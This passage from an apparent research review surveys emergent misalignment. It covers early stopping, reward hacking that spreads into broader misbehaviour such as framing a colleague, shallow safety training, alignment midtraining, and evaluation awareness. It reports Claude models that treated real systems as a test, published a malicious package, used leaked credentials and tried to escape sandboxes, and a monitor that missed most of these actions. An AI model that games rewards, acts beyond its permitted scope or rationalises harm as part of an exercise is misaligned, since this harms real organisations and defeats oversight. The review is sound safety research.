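In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The models made only one pass over 5,400 examples, so "overtrained" in the title doesn't mean that they saw the same examples too many times. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen about 1,000 examples and had learned nearly all it would learn about writing insecure code. The misalignment appeared later, while it trained on thousands of new examples of the same task.

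OpenAI doesn't give outside users copies of GPT-4o from the middle of training, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried a much lower learning rate. This kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Like early stopping, the lower rate seems to work by leaving the model closer to where it started, since it makes smaller updates over the same number of steps.

The early copies may not be safe, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. With one seed, the insecure and secure copies of the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 differed by 1.34 points. This didn't count as misalignment, although a gap of 1.02 points did in Qwen3-235B, because the DeepSeek measurement was noisier. The researchers also searched backward through the saved copies for one that passed, and checking several copies makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

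Under adversarial prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1's early copy did about as well as its secure-code version, but Qwen3-235B's early copy behaved like the fully trained insecure model. For Qwen3-235B, at least, stopping early may have left the misalignment in place and made it harder to trigger.

Early stopping also failed for another kind of training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned by the same test. On average, this happened when they had learned only about 39% of the task, and no model could keep 90% of its task performance without becoming misaligned. Some of this misalignment may not be emergent, since a test about harm and human welfare partly measures what the models learned directly from the medical advice. Models that also became less truthful usually did so later, and early stopping prevented that in four of six cases.

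### Lower loss and worse alignment

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model could fit bad examples just as closely and still behave better elsewhere. Across several models and kinds of bad data, they found that misalignment usually rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* then tested whether a different route through training might reach a narrower solution. It trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using 29 schedules in which the learning rate either declined smoothly or repeatedly rose and fell. None of them produced clearly better alignment with a similar or lower loss.

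The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score. The largest advantage in alignment score was about 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only 1.5 to 4 points with 200 or more questions, so most of it was probably noise. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between loss and alignment across runs was 0.84, so loss alone accounted for about 71% of the variance in alignment scores.

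This seems to conflict with the success of early stopping, but the two studies measure learning differently. Schreiber and Goldstein scored the code their models wrote. Such a score levels off once most of the code is insecure, but the training loss can keep falling long after that.

Suppose each training example comes down to a single choice between secure and insecure code. A model that picks the insecure option half the time has a loss of 0.69. At 93% the loss is 0.073, and at 99.9% it is 0.001. Training from 50% to 93% therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 10, while training from 93% to 99.9% cuts it by a factor of about 70, even though the task score rises by only 7 points. If misalignment grows in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss, nearly two-thirds of it will appear in that second stage, when the task looks almost finished.

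Real code can be written in many ways, so its loss wouldn't get this close to zero. Still, the example shows how misalignment can seem to arise late on one measure and build up steadily on the other. Zhang and colleagues looked for better alignment at the same loss. An early copy of a model presumably has a higher training loss than the final one, so it isn't a counterexample to their finding. Schreiber and Goldstein accepted a higher loss and found that this often reduced task performance only slightly.

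The studies also agree where their data are most similar. Zhang and colleagues tested their schedules only on financial advice, and with medical advice, early stopping didn't separate learning the task from becoming misaligned either. Nobody has run the same search over schedules with insecure code, where a narrow solution might be easier to reach.

Both results imply that fitting bad data more closely tends to make behavior worse outside the training domain. They differ more on whether a developer needs the final reduction in loss. A developer who wants a model to produce flawed code for a security course could probably stop early, but no known training schedule avoids the problem for one who needs the lowest possible loss.

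### Length, topic and other surface features

Some of the reported effects may come from details of the data or the tests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples undid most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

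But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The model may have learned a different style from the long answers, which happened to keep it from giving risky advice.

Rao and colleagues reproduced the original misalignment, so their result mainly casts doubt on how quickly it can be reversed. Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code almost completely realigned GPT-4o, and that the same number of good answers about health left only 0.5% misalignment. Wang's experiments used a different model and different data from Rao's, so length may not explain their results, but those results would be more convincing if the lengths had been matched.

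Earlier work had found that the direction of the weight changes turns sharply at about the time a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues also looked for this turn. They saw one around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and later phases had many turns that seemed unrelated to behavior. This is evidence against using such turns as a warning sign. The experiment didn't test the toxic persona feature, which researchers find by a different method and can use to change a model's behavior.

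*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why studies disagree about whether mixing good examples into training prevents emergent misalignment. The length of the test prompts explained much of the disagreement. Lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

A model can also do well on the standard questions but give misaligned answers when a prompt contains a particular cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes.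 The model responded safely to a message about being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the message was about a fishing trip instead.

### One rate for many kinds of misbehavior

A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehavior have increased. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that separately scores eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous instructions. They trained eight open models on each of 13 bad datasets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts. Those models showed almost no increase in misbehavior, which suggests that the bad answers caused the increase in the others.

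EMERGE divides each change by the largest increase possible, so a rise in discriminatory answers from 10% to 28% counts as 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.2. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions but increased discrimination by 0.18 on this scale.

The rate on the old questions is still a reasonable guide to the overall amount of misbehavior, and its rank correlation with the average of the eight changes is 0.84. It is a much worse guide to which kinds of misbehavior changed. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates on the old questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior, most often deception.

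A model that looks safe on a broad test may already have become less honest, which matters for early stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein saw signs of this after training on code, when 13 runs became significantly less truthful but only seven failed the broader test. In two of the 13, truthfulness fell before the model had learned 6% of the task, so stopping early couldn't have helped.

The studies' findings also differ on which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Their largest model had only 70 billion parameters, while consistent misalignment from insecure code appeared only above 200 billion, so the results on code may be compatible. The strong correlation on medical advice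 is harder to reconcile with Domingues and colleagues' results.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed no misalignment from insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, but it was the second most susceptible of the eight models on EMERGE. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any of the 13 datasets, possibly because the training method modified only part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues used a single seed for each combination, and their models often became less coherent. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, lost nearly 7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be simple mistakes.

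### Learning to exploit a reward

Insecure code is an artificial example, because no developer would deliberately teach it to a chatbot. Reward hacking is a more realistic way for bad behavior to enter training, because reinforcement learning strengthens any cheating that the grader misses.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks because the grader didn't detect it. A comparison model trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both models scored 0% on the main test for emergent misalignment. But the cheating model was more likely to claim it had answered questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. Both tendencies grew during training. GPT-4o showed similar changes after SFT on examples of cheating, and its toxic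 persona feature became more active, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

Anthropic reported a stronger effect in 2025. Its models learned to cheat in coding environments taken from real training, then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Because outsiders can't examine Anthropic's models or environments, a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open ones (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The team trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three ways to cheat.

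When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. They became broadly misaligned much less consistently. In the most affected of these runs, the misalignment rate averaged between 4% and 6.4% across the tests, and much of it came from one or two scenarios. In one scenario, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules, and an Olmo model framed the colleague 27% of the time.

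The team also taught the models about the cheats through synthetic documents instead of prompts. The GPT-OSS models failed to learn to cheat, but the Olmo models did, and one of them framed the colleague in 65% of cases and had an overall misalignment rate of 12.8%. Even this result is hard to interpret, because a comparison model trained without opportunities to cheat had also drifted slightly toward misalignment. Training the larger Olmo model on insecure code raised its misalignment by about 4 percentage points, so learning to cheat seems to cause about as much broad misalignment in these models as training on insecure code does.

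The effect was clearer in a later experiment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that the reward favored cheating. Across five runs, misalignment rose at about the time a model began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that with insecure code, misalignment often appeared after the model had learned the task. Here it appeared with the cheating, so stopping early would help only if a developer stopped before the model discovered the cheat. The whole run lasted just 24 steps, so the developer could have very little time to notice.

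In some runs, Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment stayed close to that of models that never learned to. As with the educational code, the same actions had different effects depending on what they implied about the model. The UK team's results with inoculation prompting were less clear, and Dubiński and colleagues found in SFT experiments that prompts resembling the inoculation could bring misalignment back.

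Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view of cheating before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

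Documents had worked well in the cheese experiment, where they determined which values a model drew from its preferences. They also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions. The models expressed those positions after learning to cheat. The difference may be that a model has few associations with cheese but already associates cheating with dishonesty. Documents seem better at adding a new association than at replacing an old one.

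### From bad demonstrations to good preferences

These results show that training on a narrow task can change behavior far outside it, and that longer training often makes the change larger. Good behavior can also spread. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any of their twelve combinations of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. Similarly, in the OpenAI experiment, rewarding good traits in health conversations improved behavior elsewhere.

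But a long run on good preference data doesn't necessarily do as much good as a long run on bad data does harm. Chatbots already behave well most of the time, so good examples require much less change. Suppose a model chooses secure code 95% of the time. Training it to do so 99% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 0.025 nats on that choice. Training it to choose insecure code 95% of the time requires about 2.65 nats, roughly a hundred times as much.

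The experiments also don't show that fitting good data closely is harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and found that even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted caused more. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on benign text written by people made it slightly incoherent and occasionally misaligned, and that having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the text first reduced the problem. The cause may therefore be unfamiliar writing rather than bad content. If so, the problem would matter more for SFT, and for DPO on answers from other sources, than for RLHF, where the model learns from its own answers.

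Preference datasets also differ from these datasets in that they usually contain scattered mistakes among many sound judgments, whereas almost every example of insecure code or reckless advice was bad. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only when three-quarters of the examples were bad. Smaller shares of bad examples can still have effects that standard tests miss. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, and Dubiński and colleagues found that 5% insecure code caused misalignment when a prompt asked for answers as Python strings.

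Scattered mistakes by raters are unlikely to teach a model a consistently bad character, but a shared taste for flattery might. Training on the EMERGE dataset of flattering answers increased other kinds of misbehavior by an average of 0.33 across the eight models, more than twice as much as training on incorrect financial advice. The models learned by imitating these answers, not from comparisons, so the result doesn't show how much flattery a preference dataset would need to have the same effect, or how long the training would have to last.

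## Whether aligned behavior survives later training and hostile prompts

Training a model on bad examples shows how misbehavior spreads, and it also tests how stable the model's good behavior was beforehand. A model trained harder on good behavior should lose less of it when someone later tries to change it with a prompt or further training if hard training makes the behavior stable, and more if hard training makes it brittle. Researchers have found evidence for both outcomes.

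In most of these experiments, tighter fitting means more training toward good behavior, through either reinforcement learning or a larger set of good examples.

### Instructions to play a bad doctor

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the baseline from their main experiment with the model that spent 5% of its training on conversations rewarding good traits. Before each test conversation, they added instructions to play a character. One character gave inaccurate and misleading medical guidance, another gave mental health answers that OpenAI disallows, and a third was careful and helpful. The scores below are averages over five tests of health and mental health.

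| Character | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Disallowed mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical character lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 points and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The trait-trained model also lost a smaller share of its score, 26% compared with 64%, so its higher starting score doesn't explain the difference. The careful character raised both scores by about 0.09, so trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions about what character to play.

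The comparison is well controlled but narrow. Health was one of the twelve domains in the trait data, so the hostile instructions concerned a subject on which the model had been trained to behave well. The instructions were also fixed, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say researchers should test the effect against stronger attacks.

### Bad medical advice after good training

The same team then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers and measured how far their scores fell on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

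| Test | Fall in the comparison model | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, and their HealthBench scores fell by similar amounts. But on the three broader tests, the comparison model fell by an average of 0.36 and the trait-trained model by 0.10. The trait-trained model seems to have generalized less from bad medical advice to other behavior.

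However, this experiment compared the trait-trained model with a model from before reinforcement learning, rather than with the baseline from the earlier experiments. The trait-trained model therefore differed in having both a long run of reinforcement learning and the trait data included in that run. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that heavy reinforcement learning of any kind entrenches some good behavior. They could test this by giving the same bad medical training to the baseline, which had equally heavy reinforcement learning without the trait data. If its general misalignment score also fell by only about 0.08, the trait data probably contributed little.

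Both explanations conflict with the view that stronger optimization always makes behavior brittle, but they have different consequences for developers. If the trait data provided the protection, developers can choose which traits to protect. If any heavy reinforcement learning provides it, a long training run might also entrench bad habits, including those the model learned by exploiting errors in its reward.

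### Whether better-aligned models fall further

Schreiber and Goldstein found what looks like the opposite result. Among the open models they trained on insecure code, those that started with higher alignment scores tended to have larger drops. The correlation between starting score and change was −0.60, and it was the same after they controlled for model size.

Some of this correlation could come from arithmetic. The change is the final score minus the starting score, so a model that happens to start high will tend to show a larger fall. Suppose starting and final scores vary equally between models, and call the correlation between them ρ. The correlation between the starting score and the change is then

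−√((1 − ρ) / 2)

If final scores were unrelated to starting scores, ρ would be 0 and the formula would give −0.71, a stronger correlation than the −0.60 Schreiber and Goldstein observed. Their result corresponds to a ρ of 0.28. Under this simplifying assumption, models that started out better aligned would lose more but still tend to finish slightly ahead.

Better-aligned models might also be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. Schreiber and Goldstein partly checked this using copies of the models fine-tuned on secure code. A model's secure-code and insecure-code copies start from the same score, so subtracting one result from the other leaves the effect of the insecure content. The starting score was only weakly correlated with this difference (−0.15, p = 0.50). Most of the −0.60 correlation must therefore come from losses that secure code causes too. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest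 that well-aligned models may lose more from any fine-tuning, and that insecure code adds roughly the same harm to every model.

The check can't separate real sensitivity from the arithmetic effect, because both would appear in the copies trained on secure code. But it does show that the correlation is poor evidence that strong alignment makes a model more vulnerable to bad data specifically.

The correlation Schreiber and Goldstein found is also weak evidence against the OpenAI result. They compared models from several families, which differed in far more than how hard anyone had trained them to behave well. Some had only been pretrained and may have had little alignment to lose. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the training of a single model, and in the prompt experiment the version that started higher fell less, even though the arithmetic effect would push the other way. The correlation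 still gives developers reason for caution, because a customer who fine-tunes a well-aligned model on harmless code might weaken its alignment without noticing.

### Safety in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives an influential explanation of why safety training might be easy to undo. For Llama 2 and Gemma, they measured the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained versions at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, which means safety training had mostly changed how answers began.

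Changing how an answer begins is usually enough to make it harmless. The Llama chat model opened 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the pretrained Llama model, which had received no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing don't usually go on to help.

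The change also requires little divergence from the pretrained model. If a pretrained model begins its response with a refusal 5% of the time and training raises this to 97%, the KL divergence is about 2.8 nats, all of it in the opening words.

Qi and colleagues explain why neither SFT nor RLHF would normally affect more than the start of an answer. People who write SFT demonstrations don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy writes. Once the policy begins 99.9% of its answers to dangerous requests with a refusal, only about 10 in 10,000 samples open any other way, and harder optimization makes those samples rarer still. This qualifies the earlier argument that strong optimization is safe where the reward correctly favors refusal, because optimization can make refusal nearly certain in normal use and still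 teach the model almost nothing about recovering when an answer has started badly.

The same pattern helps explain why later training can remove refusals quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on harmful examples, its predictions for the opening tokens of a response changed most. They found two partial remedies. Training on answers that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal extended the model's safety beyond the opening tokens, and limiting how far fine-tuning could change its predictions for those tokens made its safety last longer.

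Later work suggests that the problem isn't inherent to the models or to preference tuning. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers could detect from a model's internal activity that an answer was harmful, and the signal became clearer as the answer got longer. The model therefore has the information it would need to stop, even when it continues. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training reduced the probability of unsafe answers about three times as much as standard DPO, summed over all tokens. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

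DPO may be better than RLHF at lowering the probability of the later parts of a harmful answer, because its training pairs include the whole rejected answer, even parts the policy would never generate. However, the measurements used rejected answers from the same source as the training data, so the reduction might be smaller for other kinds of harmful text.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They attribute this to the difference in size between pretraining and alignment training.

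Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a dataset well can compress it well, and a model of limited size has to divide its capacity between datasets. Under their assumptions, when the model is trained on a small new dataset, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

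The theory assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice alignment comes last, which may matter a great deal. The effect of adding alignment data is also unclear from the spring analogy. More data makes the alignment spring stiffer, but it also moves the model further from its pretrained behavior, which could strengthen the pull back toward that behavior.

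Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on smaller numbers of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but after the unsafe training they were less safe than models trained on fewer. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial decline was also faster in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

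Of the evidence on later training, this is the most direct support for the brittle view, because the researchers varied the amount of good training and the models with more of it finished lower. A higher starting point would explain a steeper fall, but not why those models finished below the others. However, the setting was narrow, since the models were small, the good training was SFT on one kind of answer, and the later training taught the exact opposite.

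The OpenAI result may be consistent with this. On HealthBench, where later training on bad medical advice directly opposed the earlier training, the trait-trained model lost nearly as much as the comparison model. It held up much better on tests that the bad advice didn't directly target. Good training may protect behavior in other areas more than the behavior that later training targets.

### Teaching good behavior before post-training

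If models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, developers could try to improve that behavior. *Language Models Resist Alignment* has encouraged work of this kind, including *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which cites the earlier paper as evidence that later fine-tuning erases behavior learned in fine-tuning much faster than behavior learned in pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment, in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents describing AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

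On questions that offered a good action and a tempting bad one, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one trained on text that rarely mentioned AI chose it 31% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. The documents were written around these same questions, but the ones about well-behaved AIs also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents.

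All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. Even the model with bad documents did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behavior in pretraining may make that behavior easier to remove in later training.

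Next, they fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models stayed close to their post-trained behavior, whereas the theory of elasticity would predict a return toward pretrained behavior. The data was harmless, so this result doesn't contradict what Ji and colleagues found with opposing data.

By contrast, all four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and the good documents gave no consistent protection. OpenAI's trait-trained model resisted similar training on bad medical advice much better. That could be because reinforcement learning fixes behavior more firmly than training on documents does, but the models also differed greatly in size and in the rest of their training.

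The aligned behavior may also have survived SFT and DPO fairly easily. The safety examples in post-training mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests from users, whereas the documents covered deception and power-seeking by AIs, so post-training was unlikely to overwrite what the documents taught. Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which most leading developers now use heavily.

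### Two results on reinforcement learning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported the effects of reinforcement learning after the same kind of document training. The team trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to solve math, coding and reasoning problems through SFT and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

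On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On tests with more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents usually led to similar scores. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly. The documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less.

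Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more encouraging conclusion. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only general SFT, mainly on harmless tasks. The second trained on documents about Claude's constitution before the same SFT. The third and fourth also trained on the documents, then on better examples of either harmless behavior or answers about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The researchers report in their shorter account that the versions that were better aligned at the start remained better aligned throughout, on honeypot tests, tests of the constitution and a broader audit.

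The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Scenarios in which an AI behaves well or badly | A subset of the same documents | Texts about Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs |
| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens in the main runs | About 340 million tokens | Over 300 million tokens in the largest set |
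| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini | Small Claude model |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, with no safety data | SFT, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Effect afterward | Large on two-option questions | Small on those questions, mostly absent elsewhere | Lead persisted on all three kinds of test |

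The later training is more likely than the amount of text to be the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic disagree, since their largest document sets were about the same size. Anthropic rewarded harmlessness, which pushed every version in the direction the documents had already encouraged. OpenAI rewarded correct solutions, so its reinforcement learning wasn't designed to maintain the lessons in the documents. Anthropic's result shows that good behavior can survive further safety training, which is easier than surviving months of training on unrelated tasks.

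The content of the documents may matter too. The OpenAI documents describe what various fictional AIs did in particular situations. Anthropic's describe the values of Claude, the character the model would later play, and its stories explain the reasons for a character's decisions. A model could learn from the OpenAI documents that some AIs behave well without learning that it is one of them. The OpenAI team lists documents about a model's own spec as an alternative worth trying.

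OpenAI's and Anthropic's results also disagree less than the headlines suggest. On OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on good documents did better than the one trained on bad documents, and both did substantially better than the one trained on neither, even after reinforcement learning. Blackmail was also one of Anthropic's main tests. Anthropic might have found a weaker effect with OpenAI's other tests, and OpenAI might have found a stronger one with more honeypots.

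During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's scores also rose on every conversation test except blackmail, although the training included no safety data. This rise makes the alternative explanation for the trait-trained model's resistance a little more plausible, since ordinary reinforcement learning can evidently change alignment scores. The rise doesn't show that the improved behavior would be hard to remove.

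A direct comparison would require training copies of one model on each kind of document, then putting copies of both resulting models through each kind of reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mainly studies this interaction between documents and later training, and describes the earlier evidence as mixed. One study it reviews found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure after SFT. Documents whose effects survive further training may therefore still give limited protection against a hostile user.

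## Whether tests can tell general alignment from training to the test

A model trained on examples that resemble a test can get the same score as a model that behaves well in general. This kind of tight fitting, as in the honeypot training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, can therefore hide brittleness.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when AI companies publish alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

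### When a model recognizes a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested. This distorts the results if the model then behaves differently than it would in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, but never in those it believes are tests. If it recognizes 95% of a developer's tests, the developer will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.5%. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in real use, its misbehavior rate there will be 9.5%. Another model that misbehaves 0.5% of the time everywhere would get the same test score. Running ten times as many tests would measure the 0.5% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two models.

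The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to search a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's researchers also found and suppressed internal activity associated with fake or suspicious situations. Misbehavior then rose on some tests, though the model still generally behaved better than its predecessors. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good scores.

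The same internal activity had grown stronger during training. We would expect this if the honeypot scenarios had taught the model to spot staged dilemmas, although other parts of its training could also be responsible.

The problem remained in 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. More detailed evidence comes from incidents in which models treated the real internet as part of a test.

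### Real systems treated as part of an exercise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents during security tests built by an outside partner. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In seven runs, four Claude models got into systems belonging to real organizations.

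In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. To check whether the evidence supported this, the researchers showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems, while the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real during the run.

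The researchers also edited the evidence and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. With signs that the repository was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time. It stopped using the original route only when the evidence stated unambiguously that the host was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

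Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Such reasoning is a problem for tests that count a model's remarks about being tested, because a remark may be an excuse for an action the model would have taken anyway. The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note.

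Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, adding a record of the company's registered web address barely reduced how often the model acted against the company, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Making a test look more realistic would therefore have done little to change this model's behavior, which depended on whether it thought it had permission.

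In these incidents, the models used the idea of an exercise to justify actions that harmed real systems. Evaluation awareness can therefore make test results look worse than real behavior, although people usually worry that it will make them look better. The effect depends on what the model thinks a test permits.

### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic had already described milder versions of this behavior in its system cards. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But the company had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

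Tests can include each of these features separately and still miss what happens when they occur together. Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and a developer is unlikely to test them all.

Monitoring had a similar weakness. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the system to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. An audit that relies on a model's own explanations can therefore miss cases where those explanations are wrong.

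### Whether newer models improved

After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight models in simulated versions of the situations. In one, models could complete a hacking exercise only by going outside its stated scope. In another, they faced coding tasks they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
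|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But on the hacking exercise they did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so those results show more of a recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement over time.

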